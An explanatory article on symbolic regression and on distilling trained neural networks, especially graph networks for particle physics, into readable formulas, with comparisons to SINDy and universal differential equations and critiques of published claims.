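# Replacing Trained Neural Networks with Formulas by Symbolic Regression

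## What symbolic regression does and what it means to distil a network

Symbolic regression is a method for finding a formula that fits a set of data. Symbolic distillation applies that method to a trained neural network. A researcher records the inputs and outputs of the network, or of one part of it, and a computer searches for a short formula that computes the same thing. A neural network is also a mathematical function, but it has thousands or billions of adjustable constants, called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit the examples. Hardly anyone can read such a function, even though it is easy to evaluate. A physicist can read a formula of seven or eight symbols, check its units and compare it with established laws.

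Ordinary regression starts from an equation whose form somebody has chosen in advance. A person who fits the line y = ax + b has already settled on a line, and the computer only finds a and b. Symbolic regression, as Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, describe it, searches over the form and the constants together. The user supplies building blocks: operators such as + and ×, perhaps functions such as sine, the input variables and some constants. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, state the problem exactly. The building blocks fix a search space F, which contains every function that one can compose from them, and the task is to find

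f* = the f in F with the smallest L(y, f(x)),

where x stands for the recorded inputs, y for the recorded outputs, and L for a measure of the distance between y and the formula's outputs, such as the mean squared error.

The choice of building blocks determines which formulas a search can find. With +, −, ×, two variables and the constants 1 and −1, the space F holds only polynomials with whole-number coefficients, so no search inside it can return a sine. When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine from the building blocks for a search on pendulum data, their program returned a polynomial in the angle that fit well and matched the first terms of the cosine's series expansion.

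### Formulas as trees

Take two particles that attract each other by gravity, with the gravitational constant set to 1. The second particle has mass m₂ and lies at distance r from the first, and Δx is the part of that distance along the x-axis. The first particle then accelerates towards the second at a rate m₂/r², and the x-component of this acceleration is m₂/r² times Δx/r, or m₂Δx/r³. A symbolic regression program stores the formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends:

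```
         ÷
       /   \
      ×     ^
     / \   / \
   m₂  Δx r   3
```

The program evaluates the formula from the bottom up. It multiplies m₂ by Δx, cubes r, and divides the product by r³.

The usual measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree. Here there are three operators (÷, × and ^), three variables and one constant, so the complexity is 7. If the user had not allowed powers, the program would have to write r³ as r × r × r, and the same function would have a complexity of 9. The count therefore depends on how the formula is written and which operators are allowed. PySR, the open-source search program described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023), counts nodes by default but lets users give more weight to some operators than to others. Cranmer defends this option on the grounds that simplicity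 depends on the reader, since a particle physicist may find a dilogarithm commonplace where a specialist in fluids would find it bizarre.

A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so a search that looked only at error would drift towards monsters. Programs return a list of candidates instead. Suppose a search on data from the gravitational example gave the following (the errors are invented):

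| Formula | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Δx/r | 3 | 0.45 |
| m₂Δx/r³ | 7 | 0.02 |
| m₂Δx/r³ + 0.001Δx | 11 | 0.019 |

Each formula in the list is longer and more accurate than the one above it. The list excludes m₂ sin(Δx), for example, which has complexity 4 and error 0.50, because Δx/r is both shorter and more accurate. The formulas that remain after all such exclusions form the Pareto front.

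A person or a rule still has to pick a row. In the toy list, the error falls more than twentyfold between the second formula and the third, then barely changes. Schmidt and Lipson saw similar drops in their fronts, and in all their experiments the formula at the drop was an exact law. But a formula can be on the front without being correct. Their front for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) also included the conservation of angular momentum, which is simpler than the energy law and only approximately true of that system at high speed.

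### The search and its cost

Most symbolic regression programs imitate natural selection. The program starts with a population of small random trees. It draws a few of them, compares their errors and complexities, and copies the winner. It then alters the copy, either by mutation, which might turn a + into a × or add a branch, or by crossover, which swaps branches between two trees. The altered copy replaces an older member of the population, and the program repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Throughout, it keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity, and these formulas form the Pareto front. PySR also periodically simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best formula.

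Symbolic regression is hard because there are so many candidate formulas. A seven-node tree built only from the four arithmetic operations has three operators and four ends, and it can take five shapes. With five variables, there are 4³ ways to fill in the operators and 5⁴ ways to fill in the ends, which makes 200,000 trees. Ten variables raise the number to 3.2 million, and fifteen nodes with five variables give about 2.7 trillion. Many of these trees are the same function written in different ways, but the count also leaves out constants. Cranmer points out that the space becomes infinite once a formula may contain any real number.

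On 32 processor cores, Schmidt and Lipson needed a few minutes for a simple oscillator and about 30 hours for the double pendulum. They report that in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the complexity of the law and roughly with the square of the number of variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) describe the growth as exponential in the number of variables and operators. The two claims are closer than they look, because although the number of possible expression trees of a fixed size grows only as a power of the number of variables, a law that involves more variables also needs a bigger tree.

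No algorithm is likely to solve every symbolic regression problem quickly. Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so a method that always found the best formula in polynomial time would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof uses one of these, the unbounded subset sum problem, which asks whether some given whole numbers can be added to reach a target, using each as often as one likes. With 6, 10 and 15, one can reach 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not 29. To turn this into symbolic regression, take a data set with a single row, in which the inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 15 and the output is the target, and allow only the operator +. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the target can be reached, so a method that solves every symbolic regression problem also solves every unbounded subset sum problem.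 This holds even if formulas may include free constants, because adding a second row in which all inputs and the output are zero forces any added constant to be zero. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how hard it is to find any particular law of physics.

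Programs such as BACON were finding simple laws in tidy data by the 1980s, and the computer scientist John Koza popularised the evolutionary version of the search soon afterwards. Schmidt and Lipson's contribution in 2009 was to look for conserved quantities in motion-tracking recordings of real oscillators and pendulums. Infinitely many expressions, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, stay constant for trivial reasons, so Schmidt and Lipson scored each candidate by how well it predicted how pairs of variables changed relative to each other during the motion. From the angles and angular velocities of a double pendulum, their program recovered its Hamiltonian, the expression for its total energy.

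Schmidt and Lipson also claimed that the program had done this without prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed that in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They showed that the scoring rule, as published for systems with more than two variables, gives every formula the same score. The rule they think Schmidt and Lipson actually used incorporates a consequence of Hamilton's equations or, with the opposite sign, of Newton's second law. The energy formula for the pendulum is correct either way, but the objection changes how much credit the search deserves, since a person can put knowledge into the scoring rule as easily as into the choice of variables and operators.

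### The networks

The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function before passing the results to the next layer. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The MLPs in the 2020 paper by Cranmer and colleagues had two inner layers of 300 units each, so there were 90,000 weights between those two layers alone.

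A graph network combines MLPs into a larger function for problems about interacting objects. For example, it might predict the accelerations of four particles, A, B, C and D, that pull on one another. Each particle is a node with a list of numbers giving its position, velocity and mass. The network calculates particle A's acceleration as follows.

1. The edge model, an MLP, takes the numbers for A and B and returns a vector, the message from B to A. The same edge model, with the same weights, also computes the messages from C and from D.
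2. The network adds the three messages entry by entry.
3. The node model, a second MLP, takes A's own numbers together with the summed message and returns A's acceleration.

The network does the same for the other three particles, which makes twelve messages in all. If vᵢ is the list of numbers for particle i, φᵉ the edge model and φᵛ the node model, then the predicted acceleration is

aᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ)), with the sum over all particles j other than i.

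(For properties of a whole system, such as its total energy, a graph network can have a third learned function, the global model.)

This structure resembles Newton's procedure, which also computes a force for each pair of bodies, adds the forces on each body and divides by its mass. But the network's messages need not be forces, because the training data contain only accelerations, a message may have a hundred entries where a force in space has three, and φᵉ and φᵛ can split the computation in many ways that give the same predictions.

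Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, asked whether the messages might nevertheless be forces. They trained graph networks on simulated bodies, limited the messages to as many components as the force vector, and recorded them over 1,000 new simulations. They then ran Eureqa, Schmidt and Lipson's search program, on the messages for a force that falls off as 1/r in two dimensions. For one entry of the message, it returned (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r², a weighted sum of the two components of the true force. The 2020 paper by Cranmer and colleagues turned this into a general procedure of designing a network whose parts suit the structure of the problem, training it, fitting a formula to each part separately, and replacing the parts with the formulas. They tried it on systems of four and eight particles with known forces, and then on a simulation of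 dark matter, where nobody knew the formula beforehand.

### What one can distil

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) extends the procedure to any component of a network written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The software records the component's inputs and outputs while the network runs on sample data, passes them to PySR, and can then replace the component with a chosen formula. The remaining weights of this hybrid network can be trained further with the formula in place.

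Instead of distilling a component such as an edge model, a researcher can fit a formula to the predictions of the whole network, in place of the original data. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2025), in *Teaching the Teacher*, find that the plain form of this method often gives inaccurate formulas. They blame a mismatch between the two functions, because the network's output can change too sharply with its inputs for a short formula to match. On a data set of Californian house prices, the network's output was on average more than fifty times as sensitive to small changes in the inputs as a formula fitted directly to the data.

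A more modest aim is to describe the network near one chosen input. SLIME, a method that Tan and colleagues build into their software, samples points around that input and fits a formula to the network's outputs there. The formula can be simple even when the whole function is very complicated, but it is accurate only near the chosen input. For example, the line 0.75 − 0.25r stays within about 3 per cent of 1/r² for distances between 1.8 and 2.2. At r = 4 the line is negative, which wrongly turns an attractive force into a repulsive one.

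Whatever the target, the formula describes what the target computes but not how its weights compute it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call an account of what a model computes functional and an account of how it does so mechanistic. Distilling a component gives a partly mechanistic account of the larger network, since a formula for the edge model reveals one of the network's intermediate steps.

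How well a distilled formula matches the network is easy to confuse with how well it matches the world. The first can be tested by comparing the formula's outputs with the network's on inputs that the search did not use. Testing the second requires measurements, or the true law if it is known. The results can differ even in the best cases. An MLP with ReLU computes a piecewise linear function, so it can approximate the smooth curve m₂Δx/r³ very closely but cannot equal it over a whole range of distances. A search might therefore return the exact law of gravitation from a network that only approximates it.

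The gap can also be much wider. Tan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Keyon Vafa and others, who trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the motion of planets. The transformers predicted accurately, but symbolic regression on them gave force laws that changed from one sample to the next, none of which was Newton's. In their own experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a network on a single trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, and distilled the MLP at its centre into formulas. The network predicted that trajectory better than the formulas did, but the formulas had a much lower average error on 200 new ones.

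## When to go through a network instead of fitting the data directly

A symbolic regression program can run on measurements as easily as on values recorded from a trained network. Training a network first takes time and data, and the formula is then fitted to the network's approximation instead of to the measurements. Tan and colleagues trained each of their graph networks on 700,000 samples for about 1.1 million steps, whereas the search for formulas used 5,000 samples and took about ten minutes on a single Apple chip. The extra work is worthwhile when the network supplies something the measurements lack, such as the values of an intermediate quantity that nobody recorded.

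### Splitting one large search into two small ones

Cranmer and colleagues explain the main benefit with an invented problem. Each example is a series of 100 time steps, with five numbers at each step, and a single output z. The true rule computes exp(x₃) + cos(2x₁) at each step, adds the 100 results and squares the total, so it has the form

z = f(Σⱼ g(xⱼ)), with g(x) = exp(x₃) + cos(2x₁) and f(s) = s².

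Suppose a search must consider 10⁹ candidates for f and 10⁹ for g. The data contain only z, so the program can test a candidate for g only in combination with a candidate for f, and there are 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. If a researcher first trains a network of the same form, with one MLP in place of g and another in place of f, they can record the inputs and outputs of each MLP and fit each one separately. This leaves 10⁹ + 10⁹ = 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a million formulas a second, the separate searches would take about 33 minutes and the joint search more than 30,000 years.

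Real programs do not try every candidate, so these figures only indicate relative difficulty. The argument also depends on the network having the right form. If z depended on the order of the time steps, no function of this form could reproduce it, because a sum is the same in any order.

As a control, Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa on raw data from six bodies under a 1/r² force, giving it the features of every body. For the acceleration of body 2 along the x-axis, one of its answers was

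0.426/(367y₄ − 1470) + 2.88×10⁵x₁/(2.08×10³y₄ + 446y₄²) − 5.98×10⁻⁵x₆ − 109x₁.

The search had converged, but all its formulas fitted poorly. This one omits the masses and body 2's own position. Its first term becomes infinite when y₄ is about 4, wherever the other bodies are.

The correct formula is a sum of five terms, one for each of the other bodies. In two-dimensional raw coordinates, it needs a tree of 99 nodes, compared with seven for m₂Δx/r³. The control was somewhat harder than necessary because it used only raw coordinates, while the searches on messages were given Δx and r as variables. But even with those variables supplied for every pair, the correct sum would have 39 nodes. With recordings of just two bodies, the formula would have only one term, and a direct search might well succeed. The network helps here because its messages, given a suitable design, correspond to individual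 forces, whereas the data contain only the total effect of all five.

### Finding variables in which the law is short

Sometimes a researcher has measured the wrong variables. The Lorenz system has three variables, but Tan and colleagues observed it through ten channels, each a random linear mixture of all three. Their network compressed the ten channels to three numbers with a linear layer, computed the rates of change of those numbers with an MLP, and converted the result back to ten channels. They trained it on the first half of one long trajectory and distilled the MLP into three formulas built from +, − and ×.

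On that first half, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the network and 15.5 for the formulas, both very small compared with a variance of about 8,600. The errors on the second half were almost the same. Retraining the linear layer with the formulas in place reduced their error to between 12 and 13, still above the network's. On the 200 new trajectories, the formulas did better than the network even without this retraining, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the MLP had overfitted to the one trajectory it was trained on.

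However, the formulas are not the Lorenz equations in other coordinates. Two of the three distilled formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates cannot turn these into products of three.

This problem also probably didn't need a network. The channels are exact linear mixtures, so principal component analysis, a standard linear method, would reduce them to three variables. In those variables, each rate of change is a weighted sum of at most ten terms: a constant, the three variables, their three squares and their three pairwise products. Ordinary regression could find the weights. A network has a clearer advantage when the observations depend nonlinearly on the hidden variables.

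### Adding a known equation to ten measurements

A physics-informed network is trained with an extra penalty for outputs that don't satisfy a differential equation supplied by the researcher. Tan and colleagues trained one each for heat spreading along a rod, a wave, and a damped oscillator. Each network had only ten data points, computed from the exact solution. They then evaluated each network at 5,000 points and ran PySR on the results.

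| System | True solution | Distilled formula | Constant: found / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | e^(−π²αt) sin(πx) | e^(−1.981t) sin(3.144x) | α: 0.201 / 0.200 |
| Wave | sin(πx) cos(cπt) | sin(3.147x) cos(2.105t) | c: 0.670 / 0.670 |
| Oscillator | 1.005e^(−2t) cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) cos(19.625t) | frequency: 19.6 / 19.9 |

The heat and wave formulas have the right form. The oscillator formula fits well but is not an exact recovery, because it lacks the phase of −0.100 and its frequency is too low. These two errors cancel near t = 0.36, about where the ten training points end, but by t = 1 the formula lags by 0.17 radians. It also gives the oscillator a starting velocity of −2, although the true oscillator starts from rest.

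In all three cases the researchers already had the governing equation, and for the oscillator they supplied its constants too. PySR therefore found solutions to known laws, which is a more modest result than finding the laws. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same ten points, predicted much less accurately, so the supplied equation clearly helped. However, Tan and colleagues don't report running PySR directly on the ten points, which were free of noise, so it might have found the same formulas without a network. Physics-informed networks can also fail to train, because the extra penalty can make the error much harder to minimise (Lee, 2023, *Interpretable Neural PDE Solvers using Symbolic Frameworks*).

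### Using a network only for the unknown term

Often a researcher knows part of an equation. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, keep the known part as it is and let a network stand in for the rest. One of their examples is the Lotka–Volterra model of prey x and predators y:

dx/dt = αx − βxy
dy/dt = γxy − δy

Suppose that the researcher knows the birth rate α of the prey and assumes that predators die in proportion to their number, but does not know how the species interact. The equations become

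dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y)
dy/dt = −θy + U₂(x, y)

where U₁ and U₂ are the outputs of a network and θ is an adjustable constant. During training, a numerical solver computes both populations over time, and the program compares them with the measured populations and adjusts θ and the network's weights. Nobody has to measure a rate of change. Afterwards the researcher evaluates U₁ and U₂ at as many points as needed and searches for their formulas, which should be −βxy and γxy. SciML's *Automatically Discover Missing Physics by Embedding Machine Learning into Differential Equations*, a worked version of this example, uses simulated populations sampled at only 21 moments.

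The split between the known and unknown parts is not always unique. If the fitted θ were 0.3 too low, U₂ could compensate by becoming γxy − 0.3y. The whole equation would still be right, but the formula for U₂ alone would be misleading.

The same approach can reduce a search over a whole field to a search over one variable. To model a population that grows and spreads through space, Rackauckas and colleagues used a growth network whose only input was the density at a point, and a small second network for spreading. The second network learned to add the densities at the two neighbouring points and subtract twice the point's own density, which is the standard approximation to a second derivative. Symbolic regression on the growth network then returned the correct quadratic term.

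### Sparse regression without a network

For differential equations, the main rival to this route is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. The user writes down a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and y², and the program treats each rate of change as a weighted sum of them. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) writes this as

Ẋ ≈ Θξ,

where Ẋ holds the rates of change, each column of Θ holds the values of one library term at the measured times, and ξ holds the weights. The program finds the weights by regression, deletes the terms with small weights, and repeats both steps until the list stops changing. This is much cheaper than a search over trees. But the basic method can find only sums of library terms, so it would miss x/(x + k) unless the user had included that fraction with the right k.

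SINDy needs rates of change, and estimating these from measurements magnifies noise. If measurements are 0.1 time units apart and each is off by up to 0.01, the estimated slope between two neighbours can be off by 0.2. On the Lotka–Volterra data, Rackauckas and colleagues found that SINDy with smoothed derivatives failed to recover the equations, while the same regression applied to the trained network succeeded. The comparison favours the network in one respect, because the network was given the term αx while SINDy had to find the full equations.

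Much of the later work on the method addresses noise and the choice of library, as *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism* (2025) describes. *AutoSINDy* (2026) summarises two remedies for noise that need no network. Weak-form SINDy multiplies both sides of the equation by smooth test functions and integrates over time intervals, which averages out noise and avoids estimating the derivative directly. Ensemble SINDy repeats the regression on many subsets of the data and drops the terms that seldom appear.

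These remedies can fail when the data are noisy. *FoundPDE* (2026) tested smoothed and weak-form SINDy on 80 simulated trajectories from four diffusion-reaction equations, and both failed at noise levels where the paper's own learned model still recovered the correct terms. That model is generative and proposes equations from data, so the result supports using learned methods under noise but does not show that distillation would work as well.

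### What the network adds under noise, and what it loses

A more direct comparison comes from Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*. They simulated a model of bacteria adapting to a change of nutrients, which has three equations, and ran PySR both on the simulated data and on the output of a neural ODE, a network that computes rates of change. Without noise, the direct search recovered all three equations and the search through the network two. With 5 per cent noise, the direct search recovered only one, and the search through the network again found two. For the equation that the network route missed both times, the results were:

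| Data given to PySR | Formula |
|---|---|
| True equation | 2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ |
| Simulation, no noise | 2.076 − 3.77φ − λ − λψ |
| Simulation, 5% noise | 1.410 − λ |
| Network, trained without noise | 2.024 − 3.54φ − λ − ψ |
| Network, trained with 5% noise | 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ |

φ and ψ are two of the model's variables, and λ is a quantity computed from them. The network removed enough noise for PySR to find the term in φ, which the direct search had missed. But the term λψ averages only 0.045, and neither network preserved it well enough for PySR to recover it.

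The direct search used dense samples from one simulated change of nutrients, while the network was trained on sparse samples from twelve such changes. Some of the network's advantage under noise may therefore come from more varied data. Both routes also had λ as a ready-made input. When Ioannou and colleagues withheld it from the direct search, PySR recovered only one equation even without noise, partly because a fraction inside λ was nearly constant in the data. A network trained on such data would also have had little evidence of that fraction.

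A researcher can also combine a network with SINDy. In *Machine Learning Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems with Sparse and Noisy Data* (2026), a network generated long, regular trajectories for both SINDy and PySR. SINDy reliably recovered the equations of motion, even from networks trained on noisy data. PySR found the right forms for the energies, up to constant offsets, but occasionally added small spurious terms as the noise increased.

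The formula inherits the network's errors in all these cases. Cranmer and colleagues reduce the problem by refitting the constants to the original data once the formulas are in place. Refitting can correct a coefficient but cannot add a term that the search missed.

### Choosing a route

Direct search is the better choice when there are few variables, the data include the function's inputs and outputs, and the noise is low. If the user can list the likely terms of a differential equation, SINDy is the starting point that takes the least computation. When the data are noisy, its weak-form and ensemble versions are worth trying before a network. PySR suits laws that may not be sums of terms the user would think to list.

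A network is the better choice when the data don't include the function's outputs. For example, the total acceleration of each body may be known, but not the force between each pair of bodies. The researcher must then know enough about the problem to give the network a structure that matches it. A universal differential equation is suitable when part of the law is known and the measurements are too sparse to estimate rates of change reliably.

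A network is hardest to justify when it only smooths or fills in data on variables that have already been measured. In that case, a direct search on the same data, with the same variables and operators, is a control that takes little extra work. If both routes return the same formula, the network was unnecessary. If the formulas differ in a small term, they have to be checked against the original measurements, since the network may have smoothed that term away.

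## Designing the network so that one part computes one quantity

A search on the edge model can find a force law only if the edge model computes forces, or something simply related to them. Training on total accelerations does not ensure this. The 2026 review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* attributes the method's success to "the inherent interpretability of vector messages as forces". Cranmer and colleagues give a more precise reason in an appendix to their 2020 paper, extending a shorter argument they made in 2019. They sketch a proof that if a graph network predicts perfectly, and its messages have as many entries as the force has components, then the messages are linear transformations of the forces. Real networks usually violate some of these premises, and each violation changes what a distilled formula can mean.

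### From summed messages to forces

Suppose for now that every particle has mass 1, so that force and acceleration are equal. Let e₁ and e₂ be the messages to particle i from two neighbours, and f₁ and f₂ the forces that these neighbours exert on it.

1. When only one neighbour is present, a perfect network predicts that neighbour's force, so φᵛ(vᵢ, e₁) = f₁ and φᵛ(vᵢ, e₂) = f₂.
2. When both are present, the network adds the messages and nature adds the forces, so φᵛ(vᵢ, e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂.
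3. It follows that φᵛ(vᵢ, e₁ + e₂) = φᵛ(vᵢ, e₁) + φᵛ(vᵢ, e₂). The node model is additive in the messages.
4. The output of an additive function doubles when its input doubles, and the same holds for every fraction. An MLP is continuous, so it holds for every real multiple too. The node model is therefore linear, and φᵛ(vᵢ, e) = Ae for some matrix A.
5. If the message has as many entries as the force has components, A is square. Forces can point in any direction, so the outputs of A must cover every direction, and a square matrix with this property has an inverse. Hence e = A⁻¹f.

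Each entry of the message is then a weighted sum of the force's components. For a 1/r² force in three dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues obtained (0.021m₂Δx − 0.077m₂Δy)/r³ for one entry. The formula depends correctly on distance and on the neighbour's mass, but the weights 0.021 and −0.077 are arbitrary results of training, so exact recovery has to allow for a linear transformation.

### The constant offset

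Step 1 needs a network that predicts correctly for a single neighbour. Cranmer and colleagues simulated systems of four or eight particles, and Tan and colleagues used four throughout. A network trained on four particles always adds three messages. Adding the same vector c to every message and subtracting 3c in the node model would leave its predictions unchanged.

Cranmer and colleagues allow for this by including a free constant in the formulas they expect. One of their test forces is zero whenever two particles are closer than 2. The distilled formula was

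IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038,

so the message between two particles that exert no force on each other is −0.038 instead of zero.

The linear relation between messages and forces still holds, apart from the offset, when the number of particles is fixed. Moving one neighbour changes the net force by the same amount wherever the others are. The node model's response to a change in one message therefore can't depend on the other messages, so the node model has a constant slope. But this argument needs at least two messages in the sum. In a system of two particles, each particle receives only one message, so the message could be the cube of the force and the node model could take the cube root.

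The offset causes errors when the number of particles changes. With eight particles, the seven messages add 7c but the node model still subtracts only 3c, and the remaining 4c makes the prediction wrong. Training on systems of different sizes would remove the offset, because subtracting a fixed amount cannot cancel it at every size.

### The missing mass of the receiving particle

The derivation keeps vᵢ fixed, so the matrix A may differ from one receiving particle to the next. This matters as soon as the masses differ. For gravity, three possible divisions of the work between the two models are:

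| Edge model computes | Node model does | Meaning of the message |
|---|---|---|
| m₁m₂Δx/r³ | divides the sum by m₁ | force |
| m₂Δx/r³ | passes the sum on | acceleration |
| m₁²m₂Δx/r³ | divides the sum by m₁² | neither |

All three give the same predictions. Tan and colleagues found no m₁ in their formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces, and they explain its absence by the equivalence of the first two rows. Their formula for electric charges, from one entry of a pruned network, was

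q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033)/((r + 0.036)r²) + 0.086.

The edge formula for the electric force has no m₁ either, but this force doesn't depend on mass, so here the message is a force and the node model has to divide it by m₁. The edge formula alone doesn't show whether the message is a force or an acceleration. A researcher who doesn't know the law must also distil the node model to check whether it divides by m₁.

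Han, Kammer and Fink (2022), in *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions*, object that messages from networks of this design violate Newton's third law, under which two particles exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Each message leaves out the mass of the particle receiving it, which is enough to cause the violation. The message to particle 1 is m₂Δx/r³ and the message to particle 2 is −m₁Δx/r³, so they are equal in size only if the masses are equal. Cranmer and colleagues had tested their messages by fitting each entry with a weighted sum of the true force components. Han and colleagues argue that a message must fit well to be a force, but that a good fit doesn't prove it is one.

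### Spare dimensions

If the message has more entries than the force, A is no longer square and step 5 fails. Take a force in two dimensions with components Fx and Fy, and a message with three entries:

(Fx + g, Fy, g),

where g is any function of the two particles. The node model can recover the force by subtracting the third entry from the first. Symbolic regression on the first entry would look for a formula for Fx + g, and g could be arbitrarily complicated.

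With a fixed number of particles, spare entries can also destroy the linear relation itself. Suppose a particle has two neighbours on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂, and each message is (x, x²), where x is the neighbour's position. If the sums are 4 and 10, the neighbours must be at 1 and 3. The node model can thus recover both positions and compute the whole force itself, so the predictions could be perfect even though no message contained a force.

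The unrestricted networks in the 2020 paper had 100 entries per message. In two dimensions, each particle has only six features (two for position, two for velocity, and its charge and mass), so three neighbours have 18 in total. Each message therefore had ample room for this kind of encoding, and the strongest entries had almost no linear relation to the forces.

### Imperfect predictions

No trained network predicts perfectly. If each prediction may be off by up to ε, the two sides of the equation in step 3 may differ by up to 3ε, so the node model is only approximately additive. For the 1/r² force, Tan and colleagues' network with two-entry messages had a mean error of about 25, while the accelerations had a standard deviation of about 314.

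The mean absolute error also doesn't show where the errors are. A 1/r² force is 10,000 times weaker at r = 10 than at r = 0.1, so a network can get the weak forces badly wrong with little effect on the mean. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, faced this problem with the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. They divided each squared error by the square of the true acceleration, so that bodies with small accelerations counted as much as the rest.

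The derivation therefore describes the messages of an ideal network. With a real network, recovering the exact formula also depends on the search selecting a short formula over one that reproduces the network's errors.

### Narrowing the messages

The simplest way to remove spare entries from the message is a bottleneck, in which the researcher gives the message exactly as many entries as the space has dimensions. If the researcher guesses this number too low, the message has too few entries to represent the force, and if too high, it has spare entries again.

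The other methods start with 100 entries. In two of them, Cranmer and colleagues add a penalty Lₑ on the messages to the training loss:

loss = mean |true acceleration − predicted acceleration| + α₁Lₑ + 10⁻⁸ Σ w²,

where the last sum runs over all the network's weights w. The L1 penalty is

Lₑ = (1/Nᵉ) Σₖ |eₖ|, with α₁ = 10⁻²,

where Nᵉ is the number of messages and |eₖ| is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of message k. The slope of an absolute value is the same at every size, so training keeps shrinking an entry that the node model does not need until it is practically zero. The researcher then ranks the entries by standard deviation. In a network that Cranmer and colleagues trained on dark matter, one entry had a standard deviation of about 10⁻² and the other 99 were below 10⁻⁸, so one entry was clearly enough.

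In theory, however, the L1 penalty does not determine how many entries the network uses. The network could make every message ten times smaller and have the node model multiply the sum by ten, which would cut the penalty by 90 per cent with the spare entries still in use. Only the tiny penalty on the weights opposes this. The method often works, but this depends on how training behaves and does not follow from the derivation.

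The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, works by adding noise. The edge model returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of the 100 entries, which makes 200 outputs, and the network draws each entry at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. The penalty is

Lₑ = (1/Nᵉ) Σₖ Σⱼ ½(μₖⱼ² + σₖⱼ² − log σₖⱼ²), with α₁ = 1.

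Each term is smallest, at ½, when μ = 0 and σ = 1. An entry with these values is pure noise. To send a precise value, the edge model has to lower σ or use large means, and both increase the term. For example, with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 it rises to about 2.3. Shrinking the messages does not avoid this penalty, because the signal would be lost in the noise. But noisy messages conflict with the assumption of perfect prediction, and the KL networks had the largest errors in all four systems that Tan and colleagues tested.

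Unlike a bottleneck, both penalties also discourage the constant offset. The L1 penalty is lowest when each entry's median is zero, and the KL penalty is lowest when each entry's mean is zero.

### Does pruning find the dimension by itself?

Tan and colleagues add a method that prunes entries during training. At intervals, the program runs the edge model on 10,240 points from the validation data and sets the entries with the lowest variance to zero. The number of pruned entries grows until 65 per cent of the way through training, after which the network trains with the remaining entries. Pruning doesn't remove the constant offset, because the offset doesn't affect an entry's variance, and one of the pruned networks' formulas for the 1/r² force still has a constant of 0.08.

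In the main text, Tan and colleagues state that pruning requires no prior knowledge of the system's dimensionality. Their appendix repeats the claim but also describes the procedure as reducing the messages until their dimension matches that of the system. The user has to give the program a target dimension, which is set to 2 before training begins in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo*. The published method therefore determines which message entries to keep but not how many. One could repeat the training with several targets and look for the smallest that doesn't increase the error, but the published method doesn't include this step.

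The demonstration also illustrates what happens when the target is too high. Its data follow y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin(x₄), plus noise. An MLP with 32 outputs feeds a linear layer that returns y, and the program prunes the 32 outputs to two. Symbolic regression then gave:

- −9.18x₀² + (x₀ + 3.79) sin(x₄) for one output
- 9.05x₀(x₀ + 0.026x₄) − 4.99 sin(x₄) for the other.

Each output mixes the two true functions, and both formulas contain small products of x₀ and x₄ that the true function lacks. The user presumably chose two outputs because the data combine two functions, but y is a single number, so the MLP could have returned it directly as one output. The linear layer multiplies the outputs by −0.104 and 0.178 and adds them, so adding 0.178h to the first output and 0.104h to the second leaves the result unchanged for any function h.

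### Summing energies instead of forces

Energy offers a way to avoid the choice of width. In Hamiltonian mechanics, the total energy H, written in terms of positions q and momenta p, determines the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The flattened Hamiltonian network of Cranmer and colleagues builds H as a sum of single numbers:

H = Σᵢ H_self(vᵢ) + Σₖ H_pair(the two particles of pair k).

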